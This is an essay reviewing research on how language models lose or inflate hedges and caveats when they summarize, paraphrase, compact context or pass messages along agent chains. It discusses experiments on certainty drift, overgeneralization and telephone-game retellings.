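Teams of agents rarely form a simple line. Ao and colleagues cover a much wider class of arrangements by modeling the team as a network in which messages never loop back. All agents may share some evidence, individual agents may receive more from a tool or database, and the last agent acts. They compare this network with a central decision maker who sees all the same evidence and uses it optimally.

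No network can have a lower expected loss than a central decision maker who has all the evidence the network received. The network's output depends on the truth only through that evidence, so the central decision maker could imitate the network exactly and may be able to do better. Passing messages adds an expected loss equal to the expected distance between the belief that the full evidence supports and the belief that the final message supports. With the Brier score, a common way of grading probability forecasts, this distance is the squared difference between the two beliefs.

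The number of agents therefore does not matter in itself, because ten handoffs lose nothing if they preserve the right belief, while a single bad summary can lose almost all the useful information. An agent that only rereads a summary may catch a slip in reasoning but adds no information, whereas one that runs a test or looks something up can add some. When Ao and colleagues asked a model about 200 fictional entities, it answered 24.3% of questions correctly without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

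This is a weaker argument against teams than it seems, because the theorem assumes a central decision maker that has no context limit and never reasons badly over long inputs. No actual model is like that, so splitting the material among subagents may well work better than having one model read all of it. The theorem does rule out a team learning something about the world merely by talking among itself.

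Ao and colleagues also ran a relay with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 43.5% in a relay of three agents, and 22.5% in a relay of five, which is slightly below what guessing would give. These numbers are hard to apply elsewhere because the relay discarded the answer by design, and few people would build an agent system that way. The first agent had to describe what the question was about without answering it, and the later agents never saw the question or the answer options.

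In another version, the agents passed on four probabilities, one for each option, instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, three-stage accuracy was 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. This shows that the format of a message matters, but not that stating doubt helps the next agent. The first agent in the probability version had in effect answered the question, which it was not allowed to do in the prose version. The last stage then chose the option with the highest probability, so passing on only that option's letter would have worked equally well.

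### Summaries that come before the question

Compaction has its own limit, because the model must write the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a problem with two people. Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called one-way communication, for decades. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction is equivalent to it, so the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same.

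Known results apply directly to summaries. Suppose an agent lists the outside software packages that a program uses, and a user may later ask whether any of them appears on some list of vulnerable packages. Because the user's list could include any package, a summary that always permits the right answer must identify every package the program uses, so it can't be much shorter than the agent's list.

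Tirmazi and colleagues tested a real system against this kind of limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, had Anthropic's compaction service summarize it, and asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. They stated in the summary instructions that such questions would follow. Over three runs, the model was wrong 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time. The summaries described the list's general character, such as its many fake payment pages and Canadian hockey sites, and included a note that individual addresses were gone.

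Only part of this loss was unavoidable, and the rest comes from how the model writes summaries. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for recording which items belong to a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. By the theoretical bound, no method of that size could have an error rate much below a quarter on arbitrary items. The theory also implies that a summary with no restrictions on its wording can always do at least as well as verbatim excerpts of the same length, since copying excerpts is one way to write a summary. Real summaries fall well short of the best possible ones, as with the coding agents that solved more tasks with excerpts than with summaries.

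A list of 15,000 addresses is also an extreme case, and hedges take far less space. Labelling a claim as observed, quoted, inferred, guessed or disputed takes about 2.3 bits, and a "may" is one short word. Limits on space can explain why a summary loses most of a long list, but not why it drops the "may" from a claim it keeps.

A more plausible reason is that the model writes the summary before the next question is known. The agent will need the fact that the trial of drug X covered only mild cases if the next user asks about severe hypertension, but it will need the interval if the user asks how certain the result is. The summarizing model has to either guess which detail to keep or keep both for every claim in the history.

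All these results concern a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues regard this as the most favorable case, because later compactions can only discard more information. They leave open how fast errors grow with repeated compaction.

### Sending the decision without the doubt

In the many-to-one projection that Shi and colleagues describe, a near tie and an easy decision produce the same message because the interface to the next component has room for only one option. A search tool takes one query, and a structured record takes one value per field. This happens regardless of length or timing. They call a second step confidence laundering, in which a complete tool call looks executable and a filled-in field looks validated, so the next component treats a shaky decision as more reliable than it is.

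The first step is convincing for rigid formats but less so for prose, which has room for a "may". Each message about drug X could have included the doubt, but the models that wrote the messages left it out. That loss came more from the models and their instructions than from the interface.

Even when a message loses its doubt, the next agent can avoid overconfidence if it knows that its messages may conceal doubt. In another constructed example, the evidence makes a decision 95% likely to be right in half of all cases and 60% likely in the other half, but the messages look identical. Acting on a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, and a check that always finds the right answer carries a penalty of 0.1.

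| What the next agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Sees the doubt and checks only the weak cases | 0.075 |
| Cannot see the doubt and checks everything | 0.100 |
| Cannot see the doubt and trusts everything | 0.225 |

The missing information alone adds 0.025 to the loss, and trusting every message adds another 0.125. These shares depend on the penalty for checking. If it were 0.2, the missing information would add 0.075 and the misplaced trust only 0.025. The two faults are separate, and the many-to-one argument establishes only the first. The second depends on whether models take a polished message as a sign of reliability, which only experiments can settle.

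Shi and colleagues also distinguish inheriting uncertainty from estimating it again. An agent that receives a bare decision may later notice that the evidence looks weak, but it won't know what the sender was unsure about. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that human oversight cannot restore a warning lost between two components. In one of their examples, an employee asks a company policy assistant about buying a laptop for a contractor, and the passages it finds cover employees but contain little about contractors. A record of that gap would prompt the next component to search again.

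A confidence score of 60% on its own could mean that the search found too little, that the question was ambiguous or that the sources disagreed, and each problem calls for a different response. Shi and colleagues therefore consider a single score inadequate and propose passing on part of the model's internal state. Xia and colleagues point to probability ranges as another format that carries more information, because a range can distinguish a well-supported 60% from a guess.

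The sender's doubt may not be the right thing to preserve. A model can express doubt for bad reasons or express none when it should, and a handoff that faithfully preserved its level of doubt would pass on those mistakes too. If the message about drug X includes the 48 people and the interval from −1 to 9, the next agent can work out how much to doubt the result without relying on the subagent's judgment.

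## Experiments with a single rewrite or summary

In the simplest experiments, researchers give a model one human-written text, ask for one new version and compare the two. This measures how often the model strengthens a claim and how often it weakens one, rates that have to be assumed in the theory of long chains. Two detailed studies both found that most models overstate more than they understate, but they found opposite results for the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

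### One sentence in, one sentence out

Belem and colleagues started with 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in plain language. A judge model compared the certainty of each rewrite with that of its source. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that differed in certainty from the source, and the number that sounded more certain for each one that sounded less certain.

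| Model | Findings, paraphrase | Findings, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Up per down, findings | Up per down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
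| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often, and Llama weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them. In a typical case of strengthening, a paper used the hedge "appears to be" when reporting that peer influence and the culture of a medical specialty are significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the hedge and wrote that such decisions are "heavily influenced" by them.

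News rewriting changed certainty most, and news style encourages stronger verbs. The high rates for plain paraphrase are more surprising, but the instruction for scientific findings told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it strictly had to replace even a well-chosen "may suggest". The instruction for X-ray sentences had no such rule, which could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of text. Most shifts were also slight, since the rates for clear shifts were much lower.

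Belem and colleagues also applied the same judge to the news sentences that journalists had written about these findings, and 23.9% differed in certainty from the paper, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison probably favors the journalists, because the experiment used only news sentences rated as close matches to their findings, which may have excluded the worst human versions, and because the journalists had more to work from than one sentence.

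Some of the upward shifts are unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the source sentences with the most certain quarter. On scientific findings, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, while the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. These rates should have been similar if lack of room were the only cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings.

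### Larger models and longer texts

Larger models did better in some families. On news rewriting, the share of changed claims fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash still changed 69.5%, and GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

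GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 changed findings in opposite directions overall, which the total doesn't show. GPT-5.4-nano had strengthened 23.2% of findings and weakened about 21%, while GPT-5.4 strengthened 15.1%, so it must have weakened about 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 still strengthened more findings (31.7%) than it weakened (24%). A chain that uses one company's models could therefore drift in a different direction from a chain that uses another's.

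Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using 500 abstracts from the social and life sciences, which the models paraphrased or summarized in one sentence, and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Between 15% and 25% of the claims in the abstracts changed in certainty, and upward shifts were 3 to 11 times as common as downward ones. In the X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of claims changed, and upward shifts were 0.9 to 4.6 times as common as downward ones. These percentages exclude claims that a summary dropped, and the document version of the judge has been tested less thoroughly.

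### The same model, five times over

In a further test, each model repeatedly paraphrased its own output to produce five versions, and the judge compared each version with the original sentence. On scientific findings, almost all the change came with the first paraphrase. On X-ray sentences, inflation continued to grow. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. The wording changed to "may be present" in a later version and then to "are present".

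Downward shifts in certainty on X-ray sentences stayed almost flat throughout. This does not fit a model that drops and adds hedges at constant rates, because upward and downward shifts would then grow in the same proportion. Once Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had made an X-ray sentence more certain than its source, the sentence rarely changed back. Sentences that had become less certain were more likely to end up more certain later.

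Belem and colleagues suggest that X-ray sentences lose more caution because they have more to begin with. They contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the X-ray sample was chosen to include many uncertain sentences, so ordinary reports might drift less.

### Summaries of research papers

Peters and Chin-Yee studied how widely a conclusion applies rather than how certain it sounds. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading medical and general science journals. Two experts coded whether each text contained a broad conclusion, defined as one that covers a whole category, uses the present tense or recommends an action. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and the coders' agreement ranged from 0.79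 to 0.95. This is much higher than the agreement among readers judging certainty, probably because tense and grammatical subject are easier to identify.

Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to draw broad conclusions. Most often, a result about the people in a study became a statement about everyone of that kind. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized the 200 abstracts, it made this change in 51 summaries, moved from past to present tense in 41, and turned a description into advice in five. A follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, offers a possible reason. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated these general statements as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and most scientists rated them lower than laypeople did.

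For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the expert summaries' odds of containing a broad conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, and *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026), a commentary on how researchers use AI summaries, repeats the description. That wording treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76%, less than twice as many. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and summaries by university press officers might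 have set a lower standard than those by medical experts.

The Claude models stayed closest to their sources. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were simply asked for summaries, that number rose by 69 with LLaMA 3.3 70B, 45 with ChatGPT-4o and 11 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell by one with Claude 2. It rose by 20 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 with ChatGPT-4.5, yet Peters and Chin-Yee count only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly different from the abstracts. The ChatGPT-4.5 result met the usual threshold for statistical significance and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result did not, but neither met the stricter threshold set for this analysis. The evidence that Claude stays close to its sources is therefore strong for the older models and weak for the newest one tested.

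### Asking for accuracy, asking for certainty

Telling models to be accurate made the overgeneralization worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts: a plain request, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 medical summaries contained a broad conclusion, minus the number of original abstracts that did.

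| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Overall, the accuracy instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of an elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction does not tell the model to avoid broad conclusions. A model may not treat "Drug X lowers blood pressure" as inaccurate, and a request for accuracy may even encourage a more authoritative tone.

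Belem and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the meaning, then one not to hallucinate, and then one to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." The first two reduced the number of changed claims, but the changes still tended to increase certainty. With all three, increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common. The share of changed claims fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

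The instructions therefore balanced shifts in opposite directions but did not prevent most of them. Some of the remaining 40% is error by the judge, but much of it must be real. Balancing the shifts also does little to help someone reading a single claim, since an opposite shift in another claim does not correct it.

### The conflict over temperature

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, and higher settings let it pick less likely ones. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for summaries where mistakes are costly. But Belem and colleagues found that going from 1 to 0 raised the rate at which the certainty of scientific claims changed by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the claims more certain.

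These results can both be right, because a summary can broaden a claim while making it less certain. Suppose a paper reports that drug X lowered blood pressure in 48 people, and a model writes "Drug X may lower blood pressure." The new sentence is broader, since it covers everyone and uses the present tense, but also less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as an overgeneralization, while a judge of certainty would probably rate it as less certain than the original. Many of the overgeneralized summaries they found contained "may" or "suggests".

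The tasks also differ. A model summarizing an abstract can reuse its wording, so the most likely next word may often be the one in the source, which would preserve the past tense. A model told to paraphrase without copying must use different words, and at temperature 0 it will choose the most likely phrasing every time. If that phrasing is slightly too confident, removing the randomness makes the error more consistent. This would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tested it.

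The comparison itself is also uncertain, because only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries used temperature 0 and LLaMA 3.3 70B was the only model in both studies. Running the same models on the same texts and scoring both scope and certainty would settle much of the disagreement. Temperature 0 is a reasonable way to make summaries repeatable, but until someone runs that test, there is no good basis for expecting it to preserve caveats.

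### Newer models, different tasks

Later studies changed both the task and the models, so they extend these findings but don't replicate them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that seven systems wrote from many sources. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially overstated.

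On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models had lost the advantage they showed in the earlier summaries, but not necessarily because they had become worse at summarizing. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it may never have seen many of the caveats. The ratings are also rough, since a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had rated 3 or above.

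An instruction to match claims to the evidence lowered the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5. When the models also received the full text of the cited documents, the share fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet 5.

Some of the newest models can err in the other direction, by weakening claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the text, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications, even after three rounds.

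Many of GPT-6 Astra's changes were good corrections. Two doctoral students checked a sample from a version of the task with instructions to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that the model had changed 48 claims, and both considered 28 of these changes warranted by the full paper and 10 unnecessary. However, most of the extra qualifications gave a careful reader no new information.

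The polishing result is less reassuring than it seems because its main measure detects added doubt and would not detect a missing "may". *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive words held steady. Models removing hedges during polishing could explain the decline, but so could a change in how researchers prefer to write.

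### From one step to a chain of agents

A one-step rate doesn't predict the result of several steps. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the remaining X-ray sentences at each step, and none had changed back, 67% would have been stronger after five paraphrases, but only 40% were. On scientific findings, the rates hardly rose after the first step. The five-step test also used one model with one instruction throughout, whereas agents in a real system have different jobs and often run on different models. One agent might drop the reason a claim is uncertain, and another, asked to check the claim, might add a vague caveat.

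The instructions in these experiments also differ from those in a handoff. The model is told to write a news sentence, a plain-language version or a summary, usually for a human reader. An agent briefing another agent has to choose which of many claims to pass on, but a model tested on one sentence at a time doesn't make that choice.

Spitale and Germani raise a related problem with reusing summaries. A short summary may be adequate for deciding whether a paper is worth reading, but someone may later use it to write a clinical guideline, which needs the conditions the summary left out. Scoring the summary against its source cannot detect this problem, because the summary was good enough for its first purpose. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from its first use to its last.

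One-step experiments also end before another agent reads the result. They can show that a "may" has disappeared, but not whether the next agent would have taken it into account, looked for the source or acted on the claim anyway.

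## Telephone-game experiments with chains of models

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which each person reproduced a story from the previous person's version. In this design, now called a transmission chain, each participant receives only what the previous one produced. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of this research, reports that people pass on negative information more readily than positive, social information more readily than other kinds, and details that fit a stereotype more readily than details that don't. Human chains are usually short. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, an experiment with 1,080 participants, used three people per chain and describes this as standard. Chains of models are easy to extend, and several of the experiments below ran for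 50 or 100 steps.

### From stories to attractors

In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran telephone-game chains with ChatGPT in place of people. They counted how much of each type of information remained and found many of the biases people show, including those toward negative and stereotypical content. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also counted what the retellers added. People invented more than ChatGPT did, and some retold the story from another character's point of view. A model can therefore resemble people in what it keeps but invent less.

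Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied general properties of text. They ran 50-step chains with six models and 20 human-written texts, and asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Automatic scores tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To describe an attractor, they fitted a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

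The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 4 and s is 0.2, a text that starts at 0 ends at 4 and one that starts at 10 ends at 6, so both move toward 5 and the gap between them shrinks by 80%. All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but the definition requires little more than a slope below 1, so the strengths are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a looser instruction gave the models' own tendencies more influence.

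Results from the first step often predicted later ones poorly. Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. None of the four scores would detect a missing caveat.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts survive repeated translation. In each of 100 rounds, a model translated an English text into another language and back. In one original news item, slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000, and the lorry driver was fined. After ten rounds through Thai, the item described a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The number stayed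 the same in every round, but what it referred to changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

News articles lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, depending on the model. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and current ones probably handle Thai much better. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Through French, a mixture of two models did slightly worse than either alone, while through Thai its performance fell between the two.

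A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, preserved more facts, as did a lower temperature. In translation through French at a temperature near 0, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at 1 it kept falling. This makes sense because a model with almost no randomness will keep reproducing a text once it has reproduced it unchanged. These results don't show whether temperature 0 protects caveats in summaries, since translation doesn't require shortening the text, and the score measured facts, not certainty.

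### One article, a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to testing a handoff between agents. For each text, they ran 100 chains of 100 steps, all with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at temperature 1. At every step, they told the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent, and it had no memory of earlier steps.

The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 elements that Ghafouri and Ferrara had listed in advance. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 (34%) remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine. The text shrank to about 50 words, yet its embedding similarity to the original was still 0.78.

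The table gives half-lives, meaning the number of steps after which an element of that type has a 50% chance of still being there.

| Type of element | Example | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Places, sums of money, quantities | Riverside; $4.7 million | Over 100 |
| People, dates, votes | Susan Park; September 2026; 6–3 | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 62% in favor; "a turning point"; two years | 1 to 3 |
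| Hedges, claims | "likely to increase"; the timeline is unrealistic | 1 |

The name of the city survived in every chain. In the last step, the model rewrote the message for a human reader, which raised the average number of elements only from 8.7 to 8.8.

The half-life for hedges is based on only two phrases, "likely to increase", from a councilman's warning about the budget, and "acknowledged concerns", from a sentence about the mayor. Rewording can drop the phrase but keep the doubt, so the result also depends on how the count treats paraphrases. All 100 chains started with the same article, so they give a good idea of how much the model's output varies, but not of how much results vary between articles.

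Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the loss of hedges as certainty inflation, because the facts that the hedges qualified often survived. But the claims in the article, such as the councilman's objection to the timeline, disappeared as fast as the hedges did. In many chains the model may have dropped the whole warning instead of changing "likely to increase" to "will increase". Either change would make a reader too confident in the project, but requiring models to keep the word "likely" would not help if they drop the whole sentence.

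### Ten degrees of certainty

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how certainty changes, using ten short texts they wrote about artificial sweeteners and weight. The texts ranged from one that called the link "speculative" to one that called it "mathematical fact". The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain). After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts had risen by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive had fallen by 1.3 to 2.6.

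The gap between the more hedged and the more assertive half of the texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. By the measure that Perez and colleagues use, this would be an attractor with a strength of about 0.92. Texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher, at 4.54 on average compared with 4.29 for texts that began as hedged, but this difference is too small for a reader to tell how sure the original writer had been.

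The most assertive texts moved farther than the most hedged ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model has an implicit norm against overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the most assertive text had farther to go, because it started 2.8 points above 4.4 while the most hedged one started only 2 points below it.

If every message ends at a moderate 4.4, certainty is poorly calibrated, because strong evidence sounds as doubtful as weak evidence. The experiment can't show how much harm this does, because the sweetener texts differ in tone but contain no data that would justify one tone over another. Some of the changes may even have been improvements. The most hedged text says that sweeteners "might be considered by some as potential substitutes for sugar", which is far too cautious, since they are widely sold for that purpose.

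### Convergence or inflation?

Belem and colleagues found that models usually made claims more certain when they paraphrased them, whereas the sweetener texts moved toward the middle from both sides. Differences in the starting texts explain much of this conflict, because a text that starts below an attractor becomes more assertive and one that starts above it becomes less so. Scientific findings and X-ray reports contain many cautious sentences, but half of the sweetener texts were more assertive than the balanced version, and the strongest were far too assertive for a journal. Models in the paraphrase experiments also moved some claims toward the middle from both sides, strengthening many of the least certain findings and weakening some of the most certain ones. A sample of mostly cautious texts would therefore show a net increase in certainty even if models pull everything toward the middle,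 as the two-state model of hedging predicts.

The instructions also differed. A model told to paraphrase a sentence has to reword the claim and may choose a stronger verb. A model told to share the important parts of a text can omit an uncertain claim, or include it without the caveat.

The third difference is the scale of measurement. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave each text a single score, while Belem and colleagues compared individual claims with their sources. A text can stay at 4.4 while one of its claims loses a "may" and another gains one. This difference may also explain why hedges in the library article had a half-life of one step, even though the sweetener texts did not all end up sounding certain. Neither study scored the same chains both ways, which would test this explanation.

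### Disagreement becomes a framework

Attributed viewpoints also disappeared. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced text with three perspectives on how organizations should manage access to personal data. The text attributed each perspective with a phrase such as "some observers suggest" and explained that every approach has costs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 out of three perspectives remained, by keyword count, and 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off.

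In their place, terms such as "framework", "pillars" and "key principles" became 74% more frequent, and instructions such as "ensure" and "must balance" nearly tripled. The messages seldom took sides, and a judge model's rating of advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a five-point scale. But "some argue X, others believe Y" had often become an account of the three components of good data management. This is a change in evidence status, because a reader of the last message may not realize that people disagree.

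In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara combined four arguments in one message, either about housing or about a controversial campus speaker. Two were strong, meaning that they readily occur to people and seem relevant, and two were weak, meaning valid but less persuasive. After 100 steps, the strong arguments kept 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against each proposal were retained about equally well. Weak arguments usually kept more of their key terms when sent alone. For example, the environmental case for denser housing kept 34% alone but 14% alongside the others.

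A caveat might behave like one of these weak arguments. "The trial lasted only eight weeks" could survive in a message about one trial but disappear from a message that also covers five other findings. This is a guess, because the experiment tested arguments about policy, not caveats about evidence. If it is right, tests on single sentences will underestimate how often caveats are lost from reports that combine many results.

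### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five surveys. Participants read either original texts or versions that had gone through 100 steps and a final rewrite for a human reader.

Readers of the original library article gave correct answers 81% of the time on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Most readers of the retold version still knew the project's cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% could name the councilman who objected. They did sense that something was missing, rating the retold article 2.86 on a seven-point scale for containing enough information, while readers of the original rated theirs 3.49.

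In the surveys about sweeteners, by contrast, retelling improved readers' impression of the texts. Again on seven-point scales, it raised the credibility of a hedged text from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of an assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also considered the level of confidence in both texts more appropriate after retelling. They were more willing to share the retold texts, but no more willing to use sweeteners.

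The credibility ratings and the recall scores come from different texts, so the surveys do not show that people trust a retold message more while learning less from that same message. The original sweetener texts were also unusually tentative or unusually exaggerated, and a moderate version could seem more credible simply because it sounded normal. It is still unknown whether retelling makes an ordinary, well-hedged abstract more credible.

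Retelling could also make readers less confident. Participants who read the retold text about the campus speaker held much the same views as those who read the original, but were less sure of them (4.61 against 5.31). They also rated the text much less fair to both sides (4.46 against 6.46). Readers can evidently notice when a text has become one-sided, even if they can't tell which arguments are missing.

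### Chains that include people

TransTrace, the collection of summary chains by Acharjee and colleagues, allows a comparison between people and models. Participants wrote summaries of 50 to 60 words, each working only from the previous summary. The table shows a model's average estimate of the probability that a retelling follows from the original text.

| Who wrote the summaries | Steps | Probability that a retelling follows from the source |
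|---|---|---|
| Five people | 5 | 0.46 |
| One model throughout (range for five models) | 5 | 0.66 to 0.82 |
| LLaMA3-8B throughout | 5 | 0.74 |
| A person, then LLaMA3-8B | 2 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA3-8B, then a person | 2 | 0.82 |

The models added less unsupported material than people did, which fits the finding that human retellers invent more than ChatGPT. Acharjee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chains of models drift the most. Their figures contradict this conclusion. Human chains changed more per step on average than those of any of the five models and had the lowest probability in the table.

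They also conclude that mixed chains do better than chains of only people or only models. But the mixed chains had two steps and the others had five. Shorter chains have fewer opportunities for error, so the comparison can't show that mixing helps. A fair test would compare the mixed chains with the first two steps of the others.

The figures also don't show that a model can repair a person's summary. LLaMA3-8B saw only that summary, so it could restore a missing detail only from its general knowledge or by guessing. Because the score ignores omissions, a model could appear to repair a human summary by deleting every doubtful sentence, which could raise the probability that the rest follows from the source.

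### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behavior, raises the more general objection that the instructions in such experiments can produce the result. It reran a telephone game that a different Liu and colleagues had published in 2025, in which 15 agents had to relay a message "as accurately as possible". The rerun used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare 100 chains under this instruction with 100 under a neutral one and 100 under an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

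Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the original fell by about 0.011 more per step, or about 0.17 more over the whole chain. The high fidelity in the original experiment therefore came partly from the agents' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no significant difference between the neutral chains and the deliberately inaccurate ones (p = 0.079), though this result does not rule out a difference.

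This criticism applies to studies that use models as substitutes for people, and the audit exempts research on how groups of machines behave. Ghafouri and Ferrara mainly study machines, and they did not ask for accuracy, but their instruction still influences the result. A model told to "share the important parts" has to choose what to leave out, so part of the reduction from 195 words to 50 comes from following the instruction. An instruction to pass on every claim with its source and caveats might have led to a different end state, but the experiment did not test one.

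Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in summaries. This result and the rerun's could both be right, because an instruction might keep a message on topic and still make its claims too strong. The rerun measured embedding similarity, which hardly changes when "drug X may lower blood pressure" becomes "drug X lowers blood pressure".

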